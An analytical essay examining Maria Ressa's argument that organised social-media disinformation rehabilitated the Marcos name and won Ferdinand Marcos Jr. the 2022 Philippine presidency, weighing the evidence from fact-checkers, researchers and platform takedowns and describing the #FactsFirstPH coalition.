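# Maria Ressa on social media and the 2022 election of Ferdinand Marcos Jr.

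## The 2022 election and what Ressa says decided it

Maria Ressa is a Filipino-American journalist and the head of Rappler, an online news site in the Philippines. In 2021 she shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the Russian newspaper editor Dmitry Muratov. The following May, Filipinos elected Ferdinand Marcos Jr. president by a huge margin, 36 years after an uprising drove out his father, the dictator Ferdinand Marcos Sr. Ressa argues that years of organised disinformation (false or misleading content that people spread on purpose) on social media turned the father from a villain into a hero, and that the son won because of it.

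Ressa's account makes three separate claims: that people spread false history about the Marcos years, that this changed what Filipinos believed, and that those beliefs decided the election. Each claim could be true without the next one being true.

### Martial law and the family's return

Marcos Sr. won the presidency in 1965 and 1969. In September 1972, with the constitution barring him from a third term, he declared martial law. He closed Congress, shut down newspapers and broadcasters, jailed opponents and ruled by decree. He formally lifted martial law in 1981 but kept most of its powers, so Filipinos commonly use "martial law" for the whole dictatorship up to 1986.

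Official records document the abuses and at least part of the plunder. The board that ran a compensation scheme under a 2013 law recognised 11,103 victims of killings, disappearances, torture, illegal detention and other violations. In 2003 the Philippine Supreme Court ordered the forfeiture of about $658 million in Swiss deposits, far more than Marcos and his wife Imelda could have earned lawfully. Nobody knows the full total, but Ressa gives the usual accusation of $10 billion in her memoir *How to Stand Up to a Dictator* (2022).

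In February 1986, after an election that Marcos claimed to have won, huge crowds filled a Manila highway to protect soldiers who had turned against him. The family fled to Hawaii, where he died in 1989. His widow and children came home in 1991 and went back into politics. Marcos Jr. won a seat in Congress the next year, later governed the family's home province of Ilocos Norte, and reached the Senate in 2010. In 2016 he ran for vice-president and lost to Leni Robredo by about 263,000 votes out of some 41 million. He contested the result for years without success.

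In 2022 Marcos Jr. ran for president in an alliance called UniTeam with Sara Duterte, the daughter of the outgoing president, Rodrigo Duterte. Filipinos vote for president and vice-president separately, and both candidates won easily. On 9 May Marcos won 31.6 million votes (58.77%) to Robredo's 15.0 million (27.94%). He was the first president to win an outright majority under the 1987 constitution. Turnout was 83%.

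### Ressa and Rappler

Ressa made her name at the American broadcaster CNN, where, according to the biographical note in an edition of her book, she specialised in investigating terrorist networks in Asia. She was initially enthusiastic about social media. The reviewer in NPR's *Maria Ressa's 'How to Stand Up to a Dictator'* (2022) recalls a 2013 dinner at which Ressa explained how social media and big data would pay for investigative journalism and build online communities to fight corruption. Rappler had begun on a Facebook page.

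Her view changed in 2016, the year Rodrigo Duterte became president and began a "war on drugs" in which police and unidentified gunmen killed thousands of people. Rappler covered the killings, and Duterte's supporters attacked journalists online. In an essay that ZNetwork republished as *How to Fight Fascism Before It's Too Late*, Ressa writes that these attacks went on for years before Facebook did anything about them. The state also acted against her. As the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada recounts in *Who Will Win the Fight for Facts and Freedoms in the Philippines?*, the country's corporate regulator announced in June 2022, a few weeks after the election, that it was revoking Rappler's licence, and in July Ressa lost a cyber libel case that carried a prison sentence, but Rappler kept publishing.

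Ressa had a personal stake in the election. The winning vice-presidential candidate, Sara Duterte, was the daughter of the president whose government had been prosecuting Ressa. Rappler had also helped lead #FactsFirstPH, a fact-checking coalition that spent the campaign fighting the falsehoods she blames for the result. She knows the online networks better than almost anyone, partly because they targeted her. Her stake doesn't make her wrong, but it is a reason to examine each step of her argument closely.

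### Silence one story, then replace it

Her argument starts with who delivers the news. Editors at newspapers and broadcasters used to decide what reached most of the public, and they threw out at least some of what was false. Facebook then took over much of that work without taking on the editing. In the week of the election Ressa set out the consequences at length in Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Laureate Maria Ressa on Return of the Marcos Dynasty*. A platform makes its money by keeping people scrolling, so its designers reward whatever holds attention. Lies laced with anger and hate hold attention very well, and in her telling they travel faster and further than facts. (She often says six times faster, a figure from a study of Twitter.)

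She thinks the Philippines was unusually exposed to this. Filipinos had spent more time online than any other nationality for six years running, she said, while the platforms moderated content mostly in English. Institutions in poorer countries also start out weaker.

The next step requires people with a political purpose. Ressa calls their campaigns "information operations"; the more common term is influence operations, meaning coordinated efforts to shape opinion with true, misleading or false content. Her model is Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. In her book, she describes Russian operatives using fake accounts to drown out the facts and then spreading a story that Crimea had joined Russia willingly. This activity increased engagement on the platforms, which brought them revenue. On this account, Facebook and the propagandists need no secret deal because each has its own incentive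 to act.

In the Marcoses' case, operators using this method first repeatedly attack the established story, "Marcos the dictator", until people stop telling it. They then replace it with "Marcos the great leader".

If the Duterte years are a guide, the silencing works mainly through harassment. Ressa told Democracy Now! that anyone who questioned the drug war got "pounded to silence". As for the replacing, Ressa says in Asia News Network's *Powerful people use social media to 'manipulate minds'* (2022) that the Marcos camp rewrote history by pretending that the father's time in power had no dark side. The report, which first ran in the Japanese newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, describes Marcos Jr. repeatedly praising his father's infrastructure on Facebook and leaving out the human rights abuses and the allegations about the family's wealth.

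Much of that material need not be false. Marcos Sr. did build roads and bridges. Ressa is describing historical distortion in a broad sense, which includes selective claims about the past as well as invented ones. That makes her thesis more plausible, since a half-true story is easier to believe. It also makes the thesis harder to test, because politicians everywhere praise their relatives and leave out their failings.

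Ressa dates the start of the work to 2014, two years before Marcos Jr. ran for vice-president, and points to data Rappler published on the networks in 2019. She also says some of the operators were not Filipino. Her book mentions a network run from China that Facebook took down in 2020.

Ressa thinks the groundwork laid before the campaign allowed Marcos Jr. to embrace his father, which would once have been reckless. He dressed like him and opened his campaign with his father's music, which horrified people who had suffered under martial law. Ressa compared this to steering into a skid on an icy road and called it "brilliant in its own way". Marcos Jr. travelled with friendly video bloggers, kept reporters at a distance and avoided debates where someone might have asked about the dictatorship. Ressa told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2022) that his message came down to one word, "unity".

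Marcos Jr.'s embrace of his father's legacy suggests that he saw the family name as an asset, but it doesn't show how the name became one. A candidate whose family had a large and faithful following might have done the same without Facebook.

### From facts to elections

Ressa often repeats her signature argument that without facts there can be no truth, without truth there can be no trust, and without all three there can be no shared reality, rule of law or democracy.

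She tends to assert the links more than argue for them, but the idea is roughly that people build a true account of the past from many facts about particular events, such as a court ordering the forfeiture of a Swiss bank account. If half the country has a different set of facts, each half will think the other's newspapers and judges are lying, and they will have no common ground for settling any other argument.

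Voters are supposed to judge candidates on their records. Ressa thinks a false record takes that judgment away from them, even if officials count the ballots honestly. She therefore keeps asking how anyone can have integrity of elections without "integrity of facts".

This is a claim about what makes an election legitimate, and it is separate from her claim about why Marcos won. Even if every Marcos voter would have picked him without the disinformation, out of regional loyalty or dislike of Robredo, the election would still have lacked integrity by Ressa's standard, because so many people voted with a false picture of the past. Showing that disinformation changed the result would require evidence about its effect on votes. A principle about facts and trust can't provide that evidence, though readers could easily think Ressa's first claim proves the second.

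Ressa also doesn't say how misinformed voters must be before an election stops counting as fair. No electorate has ever had all its facts right, so depending on the threshold, nearly every election in history could fail her standard, or very few could.

She did not come up with any of this to explain away a defeat. She used the "integrity of facts" line at Harvard six months before the vote, as the Harvard Gazette reported in *Maria Ressa warns of authoritarians, social media disinformation* (2021), and again in April 2022, 33 days before it, in remarks that The Atlantic published as *How Disinformation Manipulates Elections*. On 3 May she told the news agency AFP that Marcos looked set to win and that this was possible only "because history shifted", as Larson (2022) reported. On election day itself, in Bloomberg's *Bongbong Marcos Win Will Mean More Disinformation*, she warned that a Marcos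 victory would show how potent misinformation campaigns still were. ("Bongbong" is his nickname.)

Ressa deserves credit for giving her explanation before the result, but Marcos's win can't confirm it, because every theory of why he was popular predicts that he would win. Telling these theories apart requires evidence about what voters saw and believed.

### How much did disinformation do?

Ressa's statements about the election vary a good deal in strength, sometimes within one interview.

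Ressa's most modest claim is that networks of pages and accounts rewrote the history of the Marcos years online. Researchers can check this by collecting the posts, but it is still somewhat ambiguous. When she says that the operations "literally changed history in front of our eyes", she could mean that the internet filled up with flattering stories about Marcos Sr. or that Filipinos came to believe them.

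A stronger claim is that the rewriting helped Marcos Jr. For that to be true, some voters must have changed their minds, or at least turned out when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The claim doesn't specify how many votes he gained, which could be a hundred thousand or ten million.

Ressa made her strongest claim on 10 May 2022, the day after the election, when she told the Yomiuri Shimbun, "He won because of manipulation." Her book says the operations turned Marcos "from a pariah into a hero" between 2014 and 2022. In a July 2022 statement for Al Jazeera, *Next few years will decide if democracy survives*, she wrote that the campaign's disinformation networks had made a hero of Marcos Sr. and that his son won an overwhelming majority "as a result".

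Taken literally, this means that Marcos would have lost without the manipulation. He beat Robredo by 16.6 million votes, so about 8.3 million of his voters, more than a quarter, would have had to switch to her to erase his lead. If the voters he lost had instead chosen minor candidates or stayed home, he would have had to lose more than half of his supporters.

Marcos Jr. narrowly lost the 2016 race, two years after the date Ressa gives for the start of the operations. Even a small effect from propaganda could have changed the result of a race that close, but he still lost. Six years later his vote had more than doubled, from 14.2 million to 31.6 million. Ressa would attribute the increase to eight years of accumulated propaganda. She may be right, but Marcos was also running for a different office, against different rivals, with a new and very popular partner.

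Ressa acknowledged this on Democracy Now! in the same week as the Yomiuri interview. She volunteered that the Marcoses "have had a loyal following". Asked about Rodrigo Duterte's influence on the result, she called it huge. She described UniTeam as a marriage of the Marcos stronghold in the north and the Duterte one in the south, and said Marcos would not have won by the same margin "if he ran alone".

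These concessions are real but smaller than they appear, and people who quote "He won because of manipulation" seldom include them. Ressa said that Marcos alone would have had a smaller margin, which does not mean he would have lost. She also does not treat the Duterte alliance as a rival explanation, because she thinks Duterte's own popularity owed a lot to social media and that the Duterte and Marcos networks had together taken over the mainstream of Filipino Facebook. On that view, the votes Sara Duterte brought were also partly a product of disinformation.

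If propaganda explains both loyalty to the Marcoses and the appeal of the Dutertes, no fact about the election could count against the theory. The theory is worth testing only if it allows that some people liked Duterte for reasons of their own. The version of Ressa's view that fits everything she said that week is milder than the Yomiuri headline quote. In that version, years of disinformation made a Marcos presidency possible, and an alliance with the Dutertes made it a landslide.

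### The same method, described in court

In December 2026 Ressa described this method again in The Hague, this time in connection with Rodrigo Duterte. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court accuse him of crimes against humanity over killings between 2011 and 2019, when he was mayor of Davao City and then president. Cole (2026) reports in *Nobel Peace Prize winner waves at Duterte as she testifies* that he denies all three charges. CNA's *'The horror'* (2026) reports that Ressa gave evidence from 1 to 3 December, the first of about 100 witnesses the prosecution expects to call.

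Her testimony concerned Duterte and the drug war, so it is not direct evidence of why Marcos Jr. won. It is relevant as her most detailed public description of how she thinks such networks operate.

Ressa told the judges, "You take a half truth, you seed it, you astroturf it," as Apacible (2026) reports in *Maria Ressa Testifies at ICC*. Astroturfing means making coordinated support look spontaneous. Prominent accounts, which she called "key nodes", then each carry the message to a particular audience. Ressa said that Duterte's supporters built this system for his 2016 campaign and used it at first to make him seem widely accepted. Once he was president, it became more organised, and they used it against anyone who challenged him or the drug war. Among the targets she listed was Leni Robredo, who would lose to Marcos in 2022, and this is about the closest the reported testimony comes to discussing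 that election.

Geronimo (2026), in *Maria Ressa: 'President Duterte said it repeatedly. He gave orders.'*, reports that Ressa called the system "propaganda on steroids" and attributed its power to speed, scale and deception. She said a post with the right emotional charge could reach millions of people within hours, and readers could not tell whether its author was a neighbour, a paid operator or the government. At one point she was getting an average of 98 messages an hour. She argued that such propaganda recruits supporters, silences opponents and makes killing seem normal, so that each new death causes less horror than the last. Umil (2026), in *Ressa's testimony proves a culture of impunity during Duterte presidency*, notes that families of people killed in the drug war were among those attacked online. *Journalist v 'Dictator'* (Cuda, 2026), a sympathetic report from the public gallery,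 says that Ressa also recited the chain from facts to truth to trust in court.

Ressa was sure that Duterte's words set off the online operation, but she said, "I don't know how involved the President was." She was as bold about the drug war as she had been in 2022, telling the court that it could not have happened on the scale it did without the systematic operations online. She makes the same jump about Marcos, from saying that propaganda helped to saying that the outcome could not have happened without it.

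Ressa named three social media personalities as key nodes: Mocha Uson, RJ Nieto and Sass Rogando Sasot. Sasot responded the same day with an email to the court's Office of Public Counsel for the Defence, calling the testimony "false and malicious". Apacible reports that Sasot admits to being an ardent Duterte supporter but denies ever working for his administration or taking money from it, and offers to say so under oath. She thus directly answers any suggestion of paid propaganda, but her denial has less bearing on whether the three coordinated their attacks, as Ressa reportedly told the court, because volunteers can coordinate too. Still, an accusation of astroturfing depends on whether the accused are an organised network or a crowd of like-minded enthusiasts, and Sasot presents herself as an enthusiast.

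In the reported cross-examination, Duterte's lead lawyer, Peter Haynes, questioned a different part of Ressa's evidence. *Ressa: no firsthand account of killings* (Apacible, 2026) reports that he asked how she could tell drug-war killings from gang murders or vigilante attacks, and that she acknowledged she had not witnessed any of the deaths or visited the scenes. She also conceded that she had not personally checked some of the original reports and had relied on her newsroom's editors for the data, as Pilipino Star Ngayon (2026) reported in *Depensa ni Duterte, kinuwestiyon ang datos ni Ressa sa drug war killings*. She replied that several news organisations' figures supported one another and that Rappler had checked deaths against police logs. The objection about astroturfing in the press reports came from Sasot, who made it from outside the courtroom.

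## The evidence that Marcos propaganda spread online

Much of the evidence that people spread false history about the Marcos years comes from Ressa's own newsroom, but university researchers and other newspapers found much the same thing. Facebook and Twitter also removed accounts for breaking their rules.

### Rappler's map of Facebook

In November 2019, Rappler published a three-part series on what it called "networked propaganda". Its reporters used the Sharktank, a Rappler database that collects posts from public Facebook pages and groups. By September 2019, they had tracked more than 360 pages and 280 groups supporting the Marcos family. They dated each page and group by its earliest post in the database and found that new pages began to multiply in 2014, around the time Imelda Marcos, at her 85th birthday celebration, hinted that her son should run for president. The pages systematically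 shared each other's posts, and well-known pro-Duterte influencers took part too.

An Inquirer reporter made a smaller count before the 2019 Senate race, in *Troll armies wage ‘history war’ to push Marcos comeback*, and found about 100 active pages and groups with more than six million followers between them. (Many people presumably followed several, so the number of individuals was lower.)

A lot of the material was about money. In May 2014 a page called Pinoy Rap Radio asked why, if Marcos had stolen billions, no later president could prove it, and claimed that Imelda had won every corruption case against her. The Supreme Court had ordered the forfeiture of the family's Swiss deposits eleven years earlier. Even so, the post had collected more than 331,000 shares by the time Rappler fact-checked it in November 2018, four and a half years after it went up. The page's administrators then deleted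 it without a correction. Other pages gave the fortune an innocent origin: the Tallanos, a pre-colonial royal family who never existed, had supposedly given the Marcoses up to a million tons of gold. (That is several times all the gold that people have ever mined.)

Other posts listed the dictator's achievements, mixing real projects with invented ones. One popular claim was that the Philippines had been the richest country in Asia, with a peso worth half a dollar or more. Rappler pointed out that a dollar actually cost 3.91 pesos when Marcos took office and 20.46 when he fled. The networks also attacked the family of Benigno Aquino Jr., the opposition leader whose assassination in 1983 set off the dictator's downfall. Posts presented much of this as history that biased journalists had hidden, which gave readers an explanation for why they had never heard it.

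The Sharktank can show what public pages posted and when, but not whether anyone paid for the posts or who did. The heavy sharing between pages suggests coordination, and Facebook removed some of the pages for "coordinated inauthentic behavior". But Rappler wrote only that the pages "appear to be" part of a systematic campaign.

After the 2022 election, Rappler published *Marcos Jr. benefited from Facebook*, in which its researcher Pauline Macaraeg says that the Marcos network had coordinated posts about Ferdinand Marcos Sr.'s supposed legacy since 2014. The volume of posts grew around Marcos Jr.'s 2016 campaign, his sister Imee's Senate win in 2019 and his entry into the presidential race in 2021. Macaraeg concluded that he had a head start over every other candidate. The article fits Rappler's earlier series but adds little that outsiders can check. It gives no counts of pages or posts,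 and it dates the research to 2014–2022 in one place and 2014–2020 in another.

### A false claim with 187 million views

One of the most successful falsehoods came from a September 2018 video on Marcos Jr.'s Facebook page, in which he interviewed Juan Ponce Enrile, his father's former defence minister. "Name me one person who was arrested simply because he criticized Marcos," Enrile said, according to the transcript in Rappler's fact-check. "None."

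"We name one: our father," replied the family of the late senator Jose Diokno, as the Inquirer reported in *Diokno family blasts Enrile’s ‘false’ claims on martial law*. Diokno opposed martial law openly. The military arrested him in September 1972 and held him for two years without charge. Enrile could hardly have forgotten, because he brought up Diokno's detention in the same conversation, claiming that Diokno hadn't wanted to be released. (His family says he refused to sign parts of a pledge of allegiance.)

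Court records also cast doubt on Enrile's claim. The Philippine Supreme Court's *In the Matter of the Petition for Habeas Corpus* (1974) decided petitions from detained politicians and journalists, including Aquino, and named Enrile as the respondent. His best defence would be the word "simply", since the official reason for the arrests, according to the digest in Jur.ph's *In re Aquino Jr. v. Enrile*, was an alleged conspiracy to seize power. But if the government believed this about Diokno, it had two years to charge him and did not. Amnesty International estimates that 70,000 people were imprisoned under martial law, and in 2013 Enrile, as Senate president, signed the law that compensated victims.

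VERA Files' *Disinformation attempts to rehabilitate the Marcoses, disparage EDSA* (2022) reports that the claim had 187,703,980 views and 95,842 interactions (likes, shares and comments). The figures come from Tsek.ph, a fact-checking project of universities, newsrooms and civic groups. Tsek.ph got them from CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Facebook's parent company, Meta, that tracked public pages and groups. About 40 million of the views came after the claim resurfaced in September 2021, just before Marcos announced his candidacy.

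The 187 million views can't represent 187 million Filipinos, since the country has only about 110 million people. Each play counts as a view, so one person can account for many. Facebook videos play automatically as people scroll, and the company counted a view after three seconds, too short a time to hear Enrile's argument. The ratio of views to interactions is also strange, at roughly 2,000 to one. The Pinoy Rap Radio post drew about 738,000 shares, comments and reactions, nearly eight times as many as Enrile's claim. Interactions don't show belief either, since people also comment on posts that anger them.

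View counts don't measure how much viewers believed what they watched. One 27-year-old seems to have partly believed a TikTok clip in which Enrile said people could leave their homes unlocked under martial law. He told Time he wasn't sure the story was completely accurate, given Enrile's age, but he thought Enrile "knows what happened during that time."

### YouTube's recommendations

Cheryll Soriano and Fatima Gaw, communication scholars in Manila, describe in Rappler how they studied what YouTube offered people looking for history. They searched for "Marcos history" in browsers with no stored cookies, then recorded the results and the videos that YouTube lined up to play next. They did this on three separate days and collected 600 videos.

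Amateurs had made eight of the top ten results. The first, with 1.9 million views, presented a scenario in which the Marcoses stayed in power and the Philippines became a global superpower. Around 80% of the later recommendations came from similar pro-Marcos or conspiracy channels. News organisations and historical institutions rarely appeared, though they had plenty of material on the subject.

Soriano and Gaw think the vloggers did well partly because they labelled their videos as news or education and tagged popular YouTubers. They also greeted viewers by name, asked them what to cover next and gave their followers a collective nickname. A claim that would sound absurd from one stranger is easier to accept when several friendly strangers repeat it, and YouTube's recommendations led viewers from one vlogger to others who made the same claims.

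The study is limited because most Filipinos don't search for "Marcos history", and a browser without cookies doesn't show what a regular user sees. In a broader project that followed, Gaw and Jon Benedik Bunquin mapped 2,057 channels that came up in election-related searches and recommendations between May and October 2021. Rappler reported that channels belonging to Marcos, his campaigners and allied communities made up 38% of the network in the later months, compared with about 28% for mainstream news media. Robredo was a "minimal" player.

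### TikTok and the appeal of short video

TikTok's share of the false claims that Tsek.ph checked rose from 7% in February 2022 to 13% by the end of April. By then it matched YouTube's share, though Facebook's was still much larger.

TikTok videos are short and easy to make, and the app can show a clip from someone with few followers to millions of people. In *Dance, Duet, and Disinformation*, the political scientist Maria Elize Mendoza also points to the "duet", which places a user's reply beside the original video. Someone who agrees with a video's claim about Marcos can appear beside it. Mendoza thinks amateur videos seem more authentic than a campaign's advertising and so spread more easily among friends.

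The propaganda was mostly cheerful in tone. *How the Philippines' brutal history is being whitewashed for voters* (Cabato and Mahtani, 2022) describes a craze in which young people played a martial law anthem to their parents and grandparents and filmed them singing and marching along. Others swooned over Marcos Jr.'s son Sandro. *Dictator's son uses TikTok to lead Philippines election* (Los Angeles Times, 2022) quotes a young supporter: "We don't believe the history books anymore. We have social media now."

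Mendoza tried to measure the scale in her contribution to a journal roundtable, McCargo's *Philippine Elections 2022* (2022). Four hashtags for Marcos's candidacy had just over 10 billion views between them, compared with about 6.6 billion for Robredo's top four. Mendoza took these figures in early July, two months after the election, so they include any views of videos of Marcos celebrating his win. Adding the totals also counts a video more than once if it carries several of the hashtags. Marcos's lead in views is probably real, but Robredo's videos were also widely watched, and she lost the election by a wider margin, more than two to one.

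### The Twitter suspensions

Rappler found a network of new and revived Twitter accounts promoting Marcos. According to Rappler, the accounts portrayed his family as the victims of the 1986 uprising and their return to the presidential palace as long overdue. After reviewing the accounts and hashtags, Twitter announced in January 2022 that it had suspended more than 300 accounts for breaking its rules on platform manipulation and spam. The suspensions are useful evidence because platforms can see details such as how people created and ran accounts, while outside researchers can usually only infer that accounts are fake.

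Twitter said it had already removed most of the accounts in routine sweeps before Rappler's investigation came out, according to Bloomberg's *Twitter Suspends 300 Accounts Promoting Philippines’ Marcos Jr*. Marcos's chief of staff, Vic Rodriguez, applauded the company but said nobody could be certain that all the accounts belonged to Marcos supporters, as South China Morning Post's *Philippines* reported. Marcos's camp also denied throughout the campaign that it used trolls or spread misinformation. The suspensions show that some of the apparent enthusiasm for Marcos was manufactured, but they don't establish who ran the accounts, and 300 is a small number in a country of this size.

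### Which candidates the falsehoods helped

VERA Files' *Firehose of disinformation floods run-up to election* (2022) reports Tsek.ph's final pre-election tally, which covers 685 fact-checks that the project's partners had published by the end of April. Of the false or misleading claims about Marcos, 92% favoured him, while 96% of those about Robredo were negative. People invented endorsements of Marcos by Beyoncé and the Korean band BTS, and falsely accused Robredo of bribing people to attend rallies and taking advice from the founder of the Communist Party.

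Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these aren't percentages of all false claims online. A team that disliked Marcos might look harder at posts that flattered him. I doubt that selection could produce a gap this wide, though, because false attacks on a front-runner should have been easy to find if they were common. About three in five of the claims with available data each appeared in more than 50 Facebook pages and groups.

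### Propaganda that was not false

The tally leaves out a large part of the campaign, because fact-checkers rate specific claims, and a joke or a love song set to old photographs often doesn't contain one. In *Parallel Public Spheres* (2022), the media scholar Jonathan Corpus Ong and colleagues found that much of the 2022 influence operation was neither illegal nor plainly false.

Ong's own example, in the roundtable that McCargo introduced, is a series of YouTube skits by Imee Marcos. They mocked Robredo as "Len-Len", a snobbish and bumbling character, and supporters turned the jokes into tweets and TikToks. Satire of a politician is legal, and there was nothing to correct. Ong also thinks the individual falsehoods mattered less than the story behind them, in which a liberal elite had victimised a great family. People who felt mistreated could identify with it, and correcting a claim about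 the exchange rate wouldn't change that. New Mandala's *When it comes to historical distortion, we cannot fight fire with fire* notes the same problem after the election, when platforms could not remove a cheerful vlog touring the presidential palace because it broke none of their rules.

*In this country, social media is successfully rewriting an autocratic past* (Redfern, 2022) reports that campaigns were also replacing anonymous troll accounts with "micro influencers", real people paid to post as themselves. A campaign strategist told Cabato and Mahtani that someone with 10,000 followers could earn at least $5,800 a month during election season. Gaw and colleagues (2025) later identified 1,425 influencer accounts that campaigned covertly in the election, at an estimated cost of $10.9 million to $27 million. Those figures cover the whole election, not just Marcos. According to Fulcrum,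 some 44,530 influencers took part, so the covert accounts were about 3% of the total.

Election rules required paid influencers to report their payments, so some of this propaganda may have been unlawful even when it was accurate. But outsiders often couldn't tell a paid post from a sincere one. This both supports and weakens Ressa's case, because there was more propaganda than the fact-checks recorded, but "disinformation" describes much of it poorly.

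### "Six times faster" and Cambridge Analytica

Ressa often supports her argument with two pieces of evidence from outside the Philippines, and neither can bear much weight here.

Ressa's claim that lies spread six times faster than facts comes from *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, all of stories that fact-checkers had ruled true or false. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The study covered only Twitter, but Ressa applies its finding to the Philippines, where Facebook dominated.

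In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data. When they compared true and false stories that had reached the same number of people, the reported differences in how the stories spread almost disappeared. False stories still tended to reach more people, so Ressa's general worry still stands, but her figure for how fast lies spread doesn't apply to every lie. The findings also have little bearing on the singalongs and romances that did so well for the Marcoses, many of which weren't false news stories.

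Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data. Facebook estimated in 2018 that the firm might have improperly obtained data from up to 87 million accounts. About 1.2 million of these were Filipino, more than from any other country except the United States. Christopher Wylie, a former employee turned whistleblower, told Ressa in 2019 that the company and its parent had tested methods of manipulating voters in the Philippines. Another former employee, Brittany Kaiser, told Rappler in 2020 that Marcos Jr. had asked the firm to rebrand his family, which his spokesman denied.

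The number of accounts is a count of people whose data the firm might have held. Wylie described what the firm tried to do, and Kaiser described a request. None of this evidence shows that any Filipino changed their vote, and the firm had obvious commercial reasons to exaggerate its powers to clients. The data also dates from years before the 2022 election.

### Reach and votes

There is strong evidence of a large pro-Marcos propaganda network with consistent themes and an enormous audience. Rappler's 2019 series also suggested that the strategy was working, since Marcos had nearly won the vice-presidency in 2016 and Imee had since won a Senate seat. But popular politicians also attract fan pages. Gaw and Bunquin's project found that Marcos's supporters were "virtually absent" as a group on Twitter from May to July 2021 and formed a distinct group between August and October, as he prepared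 to run, so at least some of the online activity followed the campaign.

Toff Rada, TikTok's head of public policy in the Philippines, made a blunter objection in The Philippine Star's *TikTok as battleground* (2022). He argued that if social media had been the key battleground, the Manila mayor Isko Moreno should have been the front-runner. Moreno got fewer than two million votes. Willie Ong, a doctor with 16 million Facebook followers, came a distant fourth for vice-president. TikTok had an interest in playing down its influence, and neither Moreno nor Ong had spent eight years rebuilding a family name, as Marcos had. Still, Rada's examples show that an online following can be a poor predictor of votes.

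## How #FactsFirstPH worked and why Ressa thinks it fell short

Rappler and its partners launched #FactsFirstPH in January 2022, four months before the vote, when Marcos already led the polls. It started with more than 120 organisations and grew to 143. Meedan, a San Francisco technology organisation, supplied Check, the platform members used to handle tips from the public. Meedan also trained members to cope with the disturbing material they would see. The other main technology partner was the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for supporting journalism.

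### One false claim, four layers

Someone who received the story of the Tallano family's gold in a group chat in February 2022 could forward it to a newsroom's tip line on Messenger, Viber or Twitter. Sixteen news organisations, some national and some very small, took part in this first layer. Ressa explained in *Supporting fact-checking communities with Nobel laureate Maria Ressa*, a 2022 keynote speech, that they all saw the same tips, whichever newsroom had received them. One newsroom could check the gold story and publish a verdict, which the others could republish freely.

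The fact-check then went to the mesh, which consisted of 116 civic groups, churches and businesses. Rappler's *FactsFirstPH* page lists their jobs as watching for claims, sharing fact-checks, translating them into Philippine languages and running campaigns. A church group might post the gold verdict in Cebuano, and a cartoonist might turn it into a comic strip. Gonzales explains in *Silence, apathy become a 'force of evil' in information war* that a fact-check from one newsroom reaches only that newsroom's followers, so the mesh was meant to reach the followers of every member as well.

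Ressa wanted the mesh to share fact-checks "with emotions", because she thinks the platforms' algorithms bury plain facts. In a conversation published by Poynter (2024), she called the whole project "an influencer marketing campaign for facts". This sounds a lot like what the other side was doing, but members of the mesh had no need to pose as anyone else. (Ressa also said she had rejected a suggestion that Rappler use bots, because it would be deceptive.)

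Eight universities and research groups, including Rappler, made up the third layer. Every week they used the coalition's pooled data to report publicly on which falsehoods were spreading and which candidates those falsehoods helped or hurt. They would treat the gold post as one data point among thousands.

The fourth layer was made up of lawyers, whose main job was to protect the people working in the other three. They would probably have done nothing about the gold story, since it's hard to see whom they could sue over a made-up royal family. Ressa said in 2022 that the lawyers had filed more than 20 cases to protect journalists, fact-checkers and the integrity of the election, and in 2024 she put the number at more than 21 in three months. She didn't say how the courts ruled.

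The older project Tsek.ph had a narrower design. Journalism professors at the University of the Philippines have run it since 2019, and in the 2022 election it had 34 partners from newsrooms, universities and civic groups. Ma. Diosa Labiste, one of its coordinators, writes in Fulcrum's *Fact-checking in the Philippines* that it published more than 1,000 fact-checks between November 2021 and June 2022. #FactsFirstPH did a similar amount of checking, but its main innovation was that most of its members were there to spread fact-checks rather than write them.

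### Research on pages that looked non-political

On 8 April 2022 the coalition held a briefing about Facebook pages that seemed unrelated to politics. Jon Benedik Bunquin, who also worked on the YouTube mapping project, and his co-authors began with about 2.2 million posts about the election from May 2021 to January 2022. They kept posts from pages in categories such as clothing, songs and travel, and dropped any page with election words in its name or description. The remaining pages had 238,154 followers on average.

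According to the full study, which Rappler published, 61 of these pages repeatedly shared the same links within an unusually short time. In one case, 51 posts with the same content went up on different pages at 11:42:56 on 29 September 2021. The pages posed as sources of quotes about romance, heartbreak and self-help.

The coordinated links that concerned a candidate came from pages related to Senator Panfilo Lacson or the boxer and senator Manny Pacquiao, not Marcos, and the posts that appeared at the same second supported Lacson. The researchers did find disguised support for Marcos on pages presented as being about gaming or music but with "Marcos" or "Duterte" in their usernames. But non-political pages shared more posts from Robredo's official and unofficial pages than from those of any other leading candidate.

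The coalition deserves credit for publicising findings that didn't fit a story about Marcos alone. The findings also count against the view that hidden coordination wins elections, since Lacson and Pacquiao both lost badly. But the research was slow. The data stopped in January and the briefing was in April, so a voter who followed one of these pages had a month at most before the election to learn what it was.

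### Counting the output

The published totals for #FactsFirstPH differ, mainly because they cover different periods and count different things. The earliest are in Meedan's *#FactsFirstPH wins most impactful collaboration at Global Fact 9*. Ressa gave another set in her keynote, and Meedan's *Philippines election 2022* gives a longer summary with no end date.

| Source | Period | Fact-check articles and translations | Facebook posts | Facebook interactions |
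|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meedan, award notice | 1 February to 30 April 2022 | 878 | not given | over 6 million |
| Ressa, keynote | January 2022 to her speech that year | not given | nearly 11,000 by the coalition, over 15,000 by other users | nearly 9 million |
| Meedan, later summary | not given | over 1,560 | at least 22,600 | not given |

The rise from 878 to 1,560 probably reflects a longer period. Both figures include translations, so the coalition must have checked fewer separate claims. Ressa's two figures for posts add up to about 26,000, not far from Meedan's 22,600. The gap may be because Meedan counted only pages, groups and verified profiles, while Ressa included what she called "random users".

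If the nine million interactions cover all 26,000 of Ressa's posts, the average is about 350 per post. The Pinoy Rap Radio post about the Marcos fortune drew about 738,000 interactions. Meedan counted 218 short videos from the coalition, with 4.93 million views in total. The top four Marcos hashtags on TikTok had about 10 billion views, roughly 2,000 times as many. The hashtag total counts some views more than once, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

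These numbers, like those for the Marcos posts, don't measure belief. A Robredo supporter who shares a fact-check about the Tallano gold adds to the total even if they never believed in the gold. To find out whether the coalition changed minds, someone would have had to ask people what they believed before and after they saw a fact-check.

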